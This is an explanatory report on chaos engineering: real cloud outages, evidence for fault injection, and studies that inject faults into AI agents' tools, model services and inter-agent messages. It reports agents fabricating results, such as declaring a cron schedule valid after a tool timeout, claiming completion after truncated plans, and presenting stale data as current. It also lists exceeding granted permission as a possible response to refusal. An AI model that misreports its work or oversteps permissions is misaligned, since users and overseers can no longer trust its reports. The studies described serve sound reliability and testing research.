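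Other systems then had backlogs to clear. Health checks failed on working machines that had not yet received their network settings, and automatic failover took capacity out of service until engineers disabled it. Virtual machines did not work normally again until 1:50pm, 14 hours after the problems began.

Fault injection could have exposed the lease problem, but probably only in a test of nearly full size. Suppose the software can renew 100 leases a minute and an attempt expires after 20 minutes. If 1,000 servers have lost their leases, the software finishes in ten minutes. If 10,000 have, it reaches only 2,000 in time, and the other 8,000 attempts expire in the queue. A copy of the system with a tenth of the servers would therefore recover without trouble. Amazon already tested its systems at scale, but is now adding tests of this recovery process.

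### One fault in several forms

The 2019 ChAP paper describes a Netflix experiment in which engineers made calls to one service return an error, and the rest of the system coped well. Netflix also had a real incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that callers use to find them. The service was unavailable in both cases, but the experiment did not reproduce the situation of a caller with no address to call. FIT, the tool that injected the error, can produce only one type of error at each point in the code, and a new version of its libraries can take many months to reach every service.

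ChAP could probably have imitated the incident without new libraries. It already redirects some users' calls from one name in the directory to another, so an engineer could redirect them to a name with no servers behind it. The test would have taken little work, but someone would have had to think of it. The ChAP paper defends injecting only errors and delays because many faults look like one or the other to the caller, but the directory incident, described in the same paper, is a counterexample.

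Amazon had a similar problem in October 2025 with its Support Center, where customers report faults. The Support Center moved to another region as designed. It gets account information from a separate system, and Amazon had built it to keep working without that system if requests failed. This time the requests succeeded but returned invalid responses, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours. An experiment that made the account system return errors would have missed this problem.

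An experiment provides evidence only about the form of the fault that it imitates, including its size, length and timing. Repeating the experiment makes that evidence more precise but does not extend it to forms that the experiment did not imitate, such as an empty directory. If 300 independent runs all succeed, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that the tested form causes a failure less than 1 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05).

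### What researchers have measured

The outages above are also a biased sample. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has a broad and significant impact, and no company can list the outages that its experiments prevented. To find out whether the method works, researchers would have to compare similar services with and without it.

For a 2025 paper, Fossati and colleagues took the top results from three search engines, removed duplicates to leave 181 texts, and selected 50 written between 2019 and 2024. They sorted the texts' advice into ten concepts, such as automating experiments, and asked engineers at the chipmaker NXP Semiconductors how important each one seemed. The paper describes what practitioners recommend, and much of that advice comes from companies that sell the tools. Although its subtitle includes "usage and efficacy", Fossati and colleagues did not measure outages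 or recovery times.

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024) reviewed 96 academic and industry sources in *Chaos Engineering: A Multi-Vocal Literature Review*. Most of the numerical evaluations they describe compare a system during an experiment with the same system in normal operation. For example, response times might rise from 18 to 27 milliseconds when engineers shut down some machines. These comparisons measure the damage done by the fault, not whether outages become rarer. Of the 25 academic studies they found from 2021 and 2022, 18 proposed a new tool or technique. Their introduction cites the losses from Facebook's 2021 outage to show why chaos engineering is necessary, and also lists Facebook among the companies that had adopted it.

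A few studies come closer to showing that chaos engineering works. Fossati and colleagues mention one by Tucker and others, mostly from Netflix's chaos team, that used historical data to identify cases where the method could have brought a business benefit. Jernberg and colleagues designed a way to introduce the method and tried it at one company, but *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025) points out that their findings are specific to that organisation.

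The most detailed figures come from Uber. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (Marcano, Mikowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that operates Uber's apps every night while injecting faults. A language model reads each screen and chooses what to tap, so engineers do not have to write a script for every city and every fault. The system breaks only services Uber considers non-critical, so customers should still be able to order a trip or a meal.

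In more than 180,000 runs since early 2024, fault injection at Uber found 23 weaknesses that the company's other tests had missed. Twelve would have stopped people from placing or completing trip or meal orders, and two crashed the app. In one case, the failure of a service with the lowest priority disabled an important payment feature.

These were real defects, but Marcano and colleagues also write that they would have become incidents. That depends on how often the non-critical services fail, which the paper does not report. Most of the discoveries came between February and May 2024, although the tests continued every night. Uber's apps may have become more robust, but the count would also have fallen if the same few types of fault had already exposed every defect they could.

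A large company could run a better test by choosing half of its services at random for regular fault injection. Suppose it has 200 services, each of which causes a serious incident about once in five years, and the experiments halve that rate. After one year, the tested group would have about 10 incidents and the other group 20. The difference between such counts typically varies by about √30, or 5.5, through chance alone, so a gap of 10 would not be convincing. After two years, the gap would be about 20 and the typical variation 7.7, which would be fairly strong evidence. A company with 20 services would probably never get a clear answer.

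Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence for the method comes almost entirely from companies' own accounts, usually written by the engineers who built the tools. Some of the better evidence is that Facebook cut the time it needs to drain a data centre from more than ten hours to less than 40 minutes. This time directly measures how quickly the company can respond to the loss of a site. Facebook also built Maelstrom in those years, so the drills can't account for all of the improvement, but engineers did learn from them which dependencies were causing the delays.

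### Live system or test copy

Practitioners disagree about whether to experiment on the live system, as Basiri and colleagues recommend. Among the writers Fossati and colleagues reviewed, supporters argue that a test copy never has the same traffic, while opponents think testing on a copy offers most of the benefit at much less risk. Marcano and colleagues say that Uber cannot accept the risk because an experiment could leave a rider stranded. They concede, though, that no copy fully matches the real system.

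Uber compromises by injecting faults only into requests from test accounts, much as Netflix's engineers start with a single account. This protects real customers, but the tests cannot reveal problems that appear only when many calls fail together. Test and live systems are also not perfectly separated. Uber found through its tests that a service in a test environment was communicating with a live one in a way that could have affected payments.

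The outages suggest that whether to test in production or on a copy of the system depends on the fault. Reproducing the interference between Amazon's Enactors would have required precise control of timing, which is much easier on a copy. Netflix could have tried the empty directory on 1 per cent of its users. To test the leases, Amazon would have had to cut a region's servers off from DynamoDB for hours. It could not do that to its customers, so it needed a very large copy or a simulation.

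### False alarms and an unused tool

When most experiments pass, a large share of the alarms will be false. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments and 10 involve a real weakness. If the analysis detects nine of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, about 20 of the 29 alarms will be false. The ChAP paper calls checking such alarms by hand "time-consuming and tedious". Software could do some of the checking, but someone would have to build it.

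If the false alarms in this example are due to chance, repeating each flagged experiment would remove nearly all of them. On a live system, though, repeating an experiment that found a real weakness would harm customers again. Uber can repeat its tests freely because they affect only test accounts. It also runs every test without the fault for comparison, which doubles the number of runs but filters out failures caused by unrelated changes to the apps or services.

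Engineers can also take a long time to fix the real weaknesses that tests find. At Uber, the median fix took 64 days, while the target for an ordinary bug that stops people from ordering is one day. Marcano and colleagues explain that these weaknesses are not yet hurting customers, so teams prioritize work they have promised for the quarter.

The same difference in priorities may explain why few teams at Netflix used ChAP when they had to design their own experiments. The ChAP team advised likely users individually and simplified the interface, but use did not spread. The team thought no interface could hide the complexity of experimenting on live traffic. Low use is weak evidence that the experiments have little value. The service teams knew their own systems and may have judged the experiments not worth the effort, but each team bears the whole burden of an experiment while much of the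 benefit goes to other teams and to customers. Uber also had trouble at first finding anyone to take responsibility for the weaknesses, and teams started fixing them only after the engineers had publicised the project.

### What staff learn

Another defence of the method comes from resilience engineering, which studies how people keep complex systems working. On this view, what staff learn about their system matters more than the bugs they find. The ChAP paper offers some support, since collecting the settings needed to design experiments was enough to reveal some mismatched timeouts. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that the ultimate result of Facebook's Project Storm was "a better understanding of where things are going to break". That understanding did not prevent Facebook's October 2021 outage, but the staff's experience helped them restart the data centres.

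If this view is right, counting weaknesses undervalues the method, and fully automatic experiments lose part of the benefit. The claim is hard to test, because companies rarely measure what their staff know. Practitioners also write little about it. Only ten of the 50 texts that Fossati and colleagues reviewed discuss communication between teams, and the NXP engineers complained that many projects concentrate on the technology and overlook the organisation.

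Fewer than 15 engineers at Uber knew the system well enough to trace a failed test to the responsible service, and tracing one took them about three hours. Partly in case those engineers left, Uber built software that ranks the services most likely to be responsible. The right service is at the top of the list half the time and among the first five 88 per cent of the time, and people without special knowledge report finding the cause in under five minutes. The company no longer depends on a few experts for this task, but its other engineers get less practice working out how the services affect one another.

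## Faults in the tools, models and messages that AI agents depend on

Uber tests its app by having a language model operate it while other services fail. When engineers instead inject faults into the tools and services that an AI agent uses, the agent's model is also being tested.

Much of the method of chaos engineering also applies to AI agents. A proxy between the agent and its tools can delay, block or change replies without any change to the agent's code, as a service mesh does for ordinary services. Researchers compare runs with and without the fault. Some also run the proxy with every fault switched off, which serves the same purpose as Netflix's baseline copy. AWS's guidance page for agents, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, recommends experiments at least once a month, with written criteria for which fallback should start, how far the service may degrade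 and how quickly it should recover.

The response to the fault changes, because the model largely determines it. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) compared three programs that run agents and found that none has a rule for retrying a failed tool call. Each adds the error message to the text the model reads next.

In one run by Iannillo and colleagues, all the tools for pricing a car refused access. The model wrote "maybe still can try?", added that the cause might be a permission problem, and kept making calls until the agent had used up its allowed steps. In all the reasoning text they examined, the model never worked out whether a fault was permanent or temporary.

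A model can also supply a fallback that nobody programmed. In another run, the tool that lists AI conferences denied access, so the agent answered from what the model had learned in training and scored 9.4 out of 10, because the conferences were well known. The same fallback on a question about today's exchange rates would produce a confident guess. A fault-injection test of an agent therefore tests the model's judgement as well as the code around it, and engineers have to repeat each test because that judgement can vary between runs.

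### Three places where a fault can enter

Suppose a travel company uses three agents. The first plans a customer's trip, the second searches for flights, and the third checks the result and replies to the customer. The flight-search tool may return last week's prices, which is a fault in a tool's result. The model provider may return a reply cut off halfway, which is a fault in the model service. Or the search agent's message to the checking agent may arrive without the fares, which is a fault in communication between agents.

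*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that injects faults into agents' tools, models and messages. It records matching traces of the normal and faulted runs, but engineers still have to compare them by hand.

AgentChaos, a tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in 2026, simulates faults in the model service. It changes the web traffic between the agent and the company that runs the model, without changing the agent's own code. The researchers tested 65 fault settings on five agent systems and four models. Every system performed worse, and the share of tasks completed at the first attempt fell by up to 50 percentage points.

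Truncated and empty replies did more harm than more drastic faults such as error messages from the model service. An error message gives the agent's code something to react to, while a truncated or empty reply affects the rest of the run without any signal. For example, if the model writes a five-step plan and the reply breaks off after the third step, the agent may carry out three steps and report that it has finished. Only 4.3 per cent of attempts to diagnose truncation afterwards were correct. The five systems ranked in the same order whichever model they used, which suggests that the design of the agent matters, but the better designs lost their advantage when a fault lasted for the whole run. These figures come from the project's own summary.

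### One faulted tool call, from injection to answer

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a workbench that injects faults into tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In one example, an agent has to check whether a schedule is valid for cron, a program that many servers use to start jobs at set times. The agent runs on Llama 3.3, a model that Meta released in 2024, and gets the verdict from a tool named validate_cron.

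1. AgentCheck first runs the agent normally. The agent calls validate_cron, gets a verdict and reports it. AgentCheck stores each tool reply together with the tool's name, the inputs and the position of the call in the run.
2. The developer chooses the fault, the tool and the call. Here it is a timeout on validate_cron.
3. AgentCheck runs the agent again on the same task. When the agent calls validate_cron, AgentCheck returns a timeout in place of the stored verdict. Other calls that match the first run get their stored replies, so the timeout is the only planned difference. If the agent makes a call that it did not make before, the call goes to the real tool.
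4. The model reads that the call timed out. It has no verdict, but the agent tells the user that the schedule is valid and has been created.
5. Fixed rules compare the answer with what happened and mark the run as a failure. A second language model adds labels such as "recovered" or "propagated", but these do not decide the result.
6. The developer wraps the tool in code that retries after a timeout and runs the agent a third time with the same fault. The wrapper catches the timeout and calls the tool again, the verdict arrives, and the agent reports it correctly.

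The fault in step 3 was explicit, and the agent still made up a result. An ordinary program could have done something similar if its error handler were empty, as in some of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. A reviewer can find an empty handler by reading the code, but has to run the agent to find this mistake.

### Explicit faults against silent ones

Mazumder and Lia wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault, and ran five agents on all of them. Two agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with different surrounding programs. The other three used DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The table's last column gives the five agents' total passes. The table omits the four types that are attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's reply. It includes rate limits and partial replies, which other studies tested.

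| Fault | Kind | What the agent receives | A sound response | Passes in AgentCheck, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Explicit | No result, then a timeout message | Retry a few times, then report the failure | 43 |
| Server error | Explicit | An error message | The same | 47 |
| Rate limit | Explicit | A refusal because of too many requests | Wait before trying again | Not included |
| Refused permission | Explicit | A message that access is forbidden | Report it | 44 |
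| Changed format | Explicit | A reply with a renamed or missing field | Point out the mismatch | 50 |
| Stale data | Silent | An out-of-date value | Check the date | 25 |
| Contradiction | Silent | Different values from two tools | Report the conflict | 26 |
| Wrong answer | Silent | Data that answers another question | Notice that it does not fit | 23 |
| Empty result | Silent | Nothing, and no error | Treat it as missing information | 21 |
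| Partial reply | Silent | Some of the data | Check for what should be there | Not included |

The five agents passed 184 of 200 runs with explicit faults and 95 of 200 with silent ones, and each agent did worse on silent faults. DeepSeek, the best overall, passed 39 of 40 explicit runs and 29 of 40 silent ones. GPT-4.1 mini also passed 39 explicit runs but only 15 silent ones.

In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population. The tool would normally return about 1.43 billion for 2024, but AgentCheck substitutes the 2011 census figure, about 1.21 billion, labeled with its year. Three agents presented the old figure as current. DeepSeek pointed out that it was out of date, and GPT-4.1 mini gave a figure for 2024.

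The two groups of scores measure somewhat different skills. An agent passes a timeout scenario if it admits that the call failed, even if it then gives up. To pass a silent scenario, it has to notice a problem without being alerted to it. Mazumder and Lia also wrote all 40 silent scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the result as a hypothesis.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which the agent usually has to finish the task despite the fault. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, which range from a single chain of calls to networks in which several tools can do the same job. Each task runs without a fault and then with each of four kinds of fault, which are either explicit or silent and either temporary or permanent. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so calling again is enough. A permanent one forces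 the agent to use another tool or, if there is none, to stop and say so. If several tools could do the job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent cannot avoid it by luck.

The study covered nine models, each tested with ordinary instructions and with instructions that warn about tool failures. If each model attempted every task once under every condition, there were 36,000 runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of four models completed, averaged over temporary and permanent faults.

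| Model | No fault | Explicit | Silent | Explicit, with warning | Silent, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 38 | 6 | 58 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71 | 45 | 8 | 54 | 39 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 57 | 30 | 8 | 35 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42 | 31 | 3 | 36 | 8 |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed half as many tasks under explicit faults as it did with working tools, and about a thirteenth as many under silent faults. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to excessive trust in tool results. A temporary silent fault should be easy to overcome, since the tool gives the right answer on the second call, but an agent that accepts the first answer has no reason to call again.

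The warning more than quadrupled Claude's and Gemini's success on silent faults, while their success without faults fell by less than three points. Both models could evidently find many of the wrong values but did not usually look for them unless warned. The warning barely helped MiniMax M2.7 on silent faults. Being suspicious is also easier in a test where most runs contain a fault than in daily use, where nearly every reply is correct.

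Gupta's earlier study, *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026), appears to contradict this pattern. It covered 1,280 trials with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on simple jobs such as booking a meeting or a flight. In the part of the study that tested one type of fault at a time, agents completed 98.75 per cent of tasks with timeouts, 97.5 per cent with partial replies and 93.75 per cent with rate limits. On these figures, rate limits, which are an explicit fault, did the most damage. Agents that met a rate limit tended to abandon the task when they should have waited.

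However, each figure comes from only 80 trials, and the three fault types caused just one, two and five failures. If timeouts and rate limits were equally harmful, a split of six failures at least as uneven as one and five would still occur by chance about a fifth of the time. It is also unclear what the agents received when a reply was partial. Gupta lists partial replies among the recoverable faults, for which his algorithm returns an error message that would make the fault explicit, but another note describes them as changed data. His tasks may also have been easy enough to finish with some data missing, so the study is weak evidence against the gap that appears in both AgentCheck and ToolMaze.

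Gupta also compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion agents, which also review their own failures and revise their approach. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while Reflexion agents recovered from 35 of 52 and made more extra calls. The difference in recovery rates could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra reflection helped.

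### Whether a larger model helps

Most researchers choose which faults to inject by judgement. Iannillo and colleagues wanted a mix that resembled real failures of MCP tools, so they collected reports from 1,774 public GitHub projects. They used GPT-4o to sort 57,240 discussions and found 14,829 that described failures. About 70 per cent of these were explicit errors, and most of the failures were permanent. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 discussions by hand and largely agreed with each other. Silent faults probably make up a larger share than these reports suggest, because users can only report faults they notice.

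Their proxy, MCP-Injector, draws faults from this mixture. It can return an error, wait 30 seconds, never answer, change a few characters, replace about a third of the words with random ones, or return data of the wrong type. They ran 25 tasks, each with its own server, on two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used three surrounding programs and three conditions (no proxy, a proxy without faults and a proxy with faults), and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model scored the answers.

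The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. It also finished fewer of the runs with faults, 91.1 per cent compared with 95.6 per cent for the smaller model, but this gap could be due to chance, and about half of it existed without faults.

The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. MCP-Injector picks a fault at random at the first tool call of a run, and a permanent fault applies to every later call to every tool. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or occasional, so in most runs the agent never had a reliable tool, and neither retrying nor switching tools could help. A larger model could do better only by giving more correct answers without tools, so the study shows little about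 which model recovers better when recovery is possible. Iannillo and colleagues note that their data cannot rule out a modest effect of model size in either direction, and that both models come from the same family.

The scoring can also reward worse behaviour. When the map tools failed, one agent told the user that it could not search for nearby places and offered another approach, but it scored zero. Another agent converted units from memory without calling the conversion tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The first agent behaved better, since a user could safely act on its answer. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also report a stricter score that gives no credit for answers without evidence from tools. Under faults, the stricter score fell by 63 per cent and the ordinary score by 58 per cent.

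The surrounding program had some influence on what agents did after a failed call. With the program that makes a new plan each round, 68 per cent of failed calls led to a different tool. With OpenAI's and LangChain's programs, the agent more often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer. Agents in LangChain's program lost the least, but the differences were barely significant, and the planning program also met about four times as many faults because it made more calls. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, Gemini passed 96 of 120 scenarios with each of its two surrounding programs.

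### Faults in messages between agents

Ordinary services exchange structured messages, and their code can reject one that lacks a required field. Agents often write to each other in prose, which is still readable with a sentence missing, so the receiving agent may continue despite the omission.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied such faults in more than 29,000 runs. They used three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work. They first disturbed the network and watched what reached the agents. Damaged packets never produced damaged messages. A fixed delay sometimes caused a late message and sometimes a timeout. A duplicated packet did not produce a duplicated message, but a retry did. Network protocols evidently remove many faults before they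 reach an agent, so the main experiments changed the messages directly.

Of the 15,882 faults that reached an agent, 80 per cent ended in a failed task. Zhou and colleagues found that 21 per cent of the 8,335 failures with complete records were silent, meaning that the run had continued past the fault without any immediate sign of trouble. The rate was 76 per cent when part of the message was missing, 26 per cent when its meaning had changed, 10 per cent when an old message arrived again and 2 per cent when a request was lost. No failure was silent when the evidence for the final decision was lost or late, because the next agent then had nothing to work with.

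The definition of failure inflates some of these figures. In one run, a message lost three required pieces of evidence, but the final answer was still correct. Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the task required evidence for the answer. That standard is reasonable for an audit, but many users would accept the answer.

The layout of the group mattered much more than the model. In the sequential layout, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker sends its findings to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a deciding agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor gives the task to the worker and checks what comes back. The flat layout is like the sequential one, but the worker also sends its findings straight to the deciding agent. Under faults, the flat groups completed 53 per cent of tasks, while the sequential and hierarchical groups each completed about 3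 per cent.

Much of this difference comes from the choice of faults. Most of the injected faults hit the worker's findings on the way to the verifier, after the second copy had already left. When the request to the worker was lost, the worker produced no findings and the flat layout gained less than one percentage point. On 1,408 matched cases, moving to the flat layout rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failures, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

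A group can also recover if it gets another chance to observe. In the website administration tasks, the worker reads a series of pages. In 110 runs with DeepSeek, a fault removed one of the results. The worker later received another table in 82 of those runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. All 28 runs in which it received no other table failed.

MAS-FIRE, by Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range of faults in groups of agents, and its classification includes messages, according to Zhou and colleagues. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) examines groups in which some members may send arbitrary messages, known as Byzantine faults. It reports that groups built on language models were more reliable than groups of traditional agents in various network layouts, and proposes giving more weight to messages from more credible agents. This does not conflict with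 Zhou and colleagues' result, because an agent with several neighbours can compare a wrong message with the others, while the verifier in a sequential group has only one source.

### What the defences gained and what they cost

Retrying was the most effective defence against explicit faults. With Llama 3.3, Mazumder and Lia's retry wrapper increased the number of passes out of ten from 3 to 10 for timeouts, from 5 to 10 for server errors and from 3 to 10 for refused permission. The wrapper adds waiting time but no agent steps, because it runs outside the model.

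These gains are close to the best that a retry could achieve, because AgentCheck changes the reply to a single call and the tool works normally on the second. In Iannillo and colleagues' mixture, by contrast, nearly all the faults last for the whole run. A real permission refusal also normally persists, so a retry only delays the report. An automatic retry can also repeat an action that has already taken effect.

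The retry wrapper did not help with stale data, where passes went from 4 to 3, because a stale reply produces no error to trigger a retry. Another wrapper, which checks the structure of replies, raised the passes for empty results from 1 to 4, and all the wrappers together raised them to 7. Stale, contradictory and irrelevant data stayed at 3 to 5 passes even with every wrapper. Combining wrappers could also lower the number of passes, as timeouts passed 10 times with the retry wrapper alone and only 6 times with all of them. Some of these changes are noise. Llama passed 8 server-error scenarios in Mazumder and Lia's first comparison but 5 in the baseline for the defences, with the same faults, so a change of two or three passes means little.

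Mazumder and Lia suggest checking timestamps for stale data, comparing results from different calls for contradictions, and testing whether a reply is relevant before the agent uses it. Ordinary code can check timestamps. If a tool's reply contains a year, the code can reject anything older than a set limit, whatever the model would have concluded. Someone has to set the limit for each tool, though, since a ten-year-old figure for a mountain's height may still be accurate.

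Zhou and colleagues tested two defences against message faults in a separate set of 1,098 runs. One sends a lost message again and discards duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if not. Of 106 failures without any defence, resending fixed 72 and the evidence check fixed the other 34, with no overlap. Resending raised the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent for lost and duplicated messages. The evidence check raised it from 56 to 100 per cent when part of a message was missing.

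The check also found errors that the final result had hidden. In a smaller experiment, every faulted run of the flat groups succeeded, but in 97 per cent of those runs an agent had accepted bad evidence. These runs still succeeded because of the second copy. If that copy had also been damaged, the success rate would have given no warning.

A second source helps only if the fault has not reached it. In one series with 18 runs per condition, the two defences together rescued all the sequential runs when the fault hit only the first delivery of the evidence, but none when it also hit the repeat deliveries. The flat groups survived faults in the repeat deliveries too, but not a fault on every route. Resending a damaged finding repeats the damage, so the worker has to reread the original web page or database.

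Zhou and colleagues compared fetching the evidence again in every run with fetching it again only after a failed check. In runs without faults, waiting for a failed check saved two web requests, about 15 per cent of the total in sequential groups and 13 per cent in flat ones, and made no difference to success. The flat layout also sends an extra message in every run.

### The models tested and those now in use

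| Study | Models | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 1,280 |
| Mazumder and Lia | Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini | 600 with faults, for the main comparison |
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B | 1,350 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Up to 36,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B | More than 29,000 |

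Only Zhu and colleagues tested recent flagship models from the large American companies. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to AFP, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters. None of the five studies includes either of these newer models. The models Gupta tested are several generations old. The studies by Iannillo and Zhou mostly used small models that a company can run on its own machines, so their results apply best to companies that choose such models for cost or privacy.

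The newest models probably handle explicit faults at least as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which passed 39 of AgentCheck's 40 explicit scenarios. Their performance on silent faults is harder to predict. Zhu and colleagues found that as models grew larger, their ability to recover improved 3.66 times more slowly than their ordinary success rate, so a new model's higher scores with working tools don't reliably predict how it will perform with broken ones. But adding one instruction raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on silent faults from 8 to 39 per cent without any change to the model. Training a new model to check tool results by default might produce a similar gain, and a test from June would then understate what that model can do.

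## How agents act when permission is refused or an action's outcome is unclear

An agent that can charge a card or delete a record can do damage as well as give wrong answers, and two kinds of fault make damage more likely. A lost reply leaves the agent unsure whether its action took effect. A refusal occurs when a system denies access, a credential expires or somebody withdraws a tool that the agent needs.

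### A payment whose reply never arrives

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer €80 for an order.

1. The agent calls the payment tool, and the payment company charges the card.
2. The connection drops before the reply arrives, so the agent receives a timeout.
3. The model reads the timeout message and calls the tool again, which is usually the right response to a timeout.
4. The payment company receives what looks like a new request and charges another €80.
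5. This time the reply arrives, and the agent reports that the customer has paid €80. The customer has paid €160.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an order as "paid" is idempotent, but charging a card is not. The payment company can make the charge safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label unique to the payment that stays the same on every attempt. If a key arrives again, the company charges nothing more and returns the original result. The software around the model should create the key, because the protection would fail if the model made up a new key for each attempt.

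Without such help from the tool, every response to the timeout is risky. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes what can go wrong with each.

| What the agent does after the timeout | If the charge went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Charges again | The customer pays twice | Correct |
| Assumes success and completes the order | Correct | The shop ships goods nobody paid for |
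| Cancels the order and sends a refund | Correct | The shop gives away €80 |
| Cancels the order without a refund | The customer pays for nothing | Correct |

The agent can also wait, but then the order stays open. Databases in a joint transaction face the same uncertainty only temporarily, because they all run a recovery protocol that resolves it. An independent company's tool runs no such protocol with the agent. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the uncertainty lasts until the tool provides a way to resolve it, such as a page that shows the payment's status, a retry that returns the original result, or a refund operation that checks whether the charge took place.

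Agents can't easily find out which tools offer this. The Model Context Protocol lets a server label each tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or in contact with the outside world. On 27 July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers in the protocol's official registry. Seventy-four per cent of the tools had at least one label, but a single publisher supplied 45 per cent of all the tools and labelled every one. Of the other publishers' tools, 47 per cent had no labels. The labels can't show whether a tool accepts an idempotency key or provides a way to look up an outcome or reverse an action. Some tools may still offer these features, since the census covered only what servers declare.

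An agent can also leave things in a bad state even when every reply arrives. In another of their examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed but together exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, and the customer has paid for a trip that will not happen. The agent did not retry anything, so idempotency would not have helped.

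### Why a safe retry is not enough

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much each protection contributes in a program that carries out actions proposed by a language model. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and moving a case to its next stage. Xu saved 96 responses from two models to 24 invented cases and replayed them in every condition, so no model ran during the trials. Xu injected ten types of fault, such as a crash just after an action had taken effect, and kept a record at the target system that was separate from the program's own. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

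The full version of the program checks authority before acting, records what it is about to do, sends an idempotency key, and, after a fault, queries the target to find out what happened. Xu compared it with three simpler versions and with versions that each lacked one protection or group of protections. The table gives the Linux results for 100 trials per version in which the reply was lost or late.

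| Version | Action took effect more than once | Outcome still unclear | Action eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler versions | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Full version that does not ask the target afterwards | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Full version | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update. They never repeated a stage change, because the target checked the case's current stage and rejected the second request. Such a check can prevent duplicates without a key.

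The middle row explains the paper's title. The protections against repetition worked every time, yet the program never determined whether its action had taken effect. A shop using it would not charge the customer twice, but would not know whether to ship the goods. This result follows partly from the program's design. When the program receives a repeated request for an unfinished action, it reports the outcome as unclear and does not send the request again. A retry that returned the original result, which Trofimov and Novikov count as a way to resolve an unclear outcome, could have settled many of these cases.

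Keeping a record of intended actions also mattered. When Xu removed the record and the functions that depend on it, the program still caused no duplicates in the trials with known results. But in all 170 trials of one comparison, the action took effect without a final record of it in the program. The reduced version recovered from 200 of 300 faults, while the full version recovered from all 300.

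These protections slow the program, and the full version completed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu made it fail to save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unfinished, because it doesn't mark an action as complete without evidence. The study is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and Xu built both the target system and all the versions. The trials reuse the same 24 cases, so the perfect scores are weak evidence about other systems. A live model might also word its second request differently, which could give the request a new key because Xu's program bases the key partly on the content. The trials could not test this.

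To inject an unclear outcome, a tester has to let the action take effect and then withhold the reply. Neither Netflix's FIT nor AgentCheck does this, so an agent that passes their tests by retrying could still charge a customer twice. Xu's first lost-reply trials included no proof that the fault had taken effect. The results in the table come from a supplement that Xu designed afterwards to include that proof.

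### What agents do after a refusal

An agent that meets a refusal can respond in five ways:

- stop and report it;
- ask somebody for access;
- look for another route that it is allowed to use;
- claim that it has finished the task;
- exceed the permission it was given.

Any of the first three can be correct. *AC4A* (2026) describes a permission system that lets users choose in advance how the agent responds. The agent can ask for access, skip the action, propose new permissions and wait for confirmation, or have a language model grant the permissions automatically. The paper rates asking and skipping as the safest. However, the agent receives this choice as written instructions, so it takes effect only if the model follows them.

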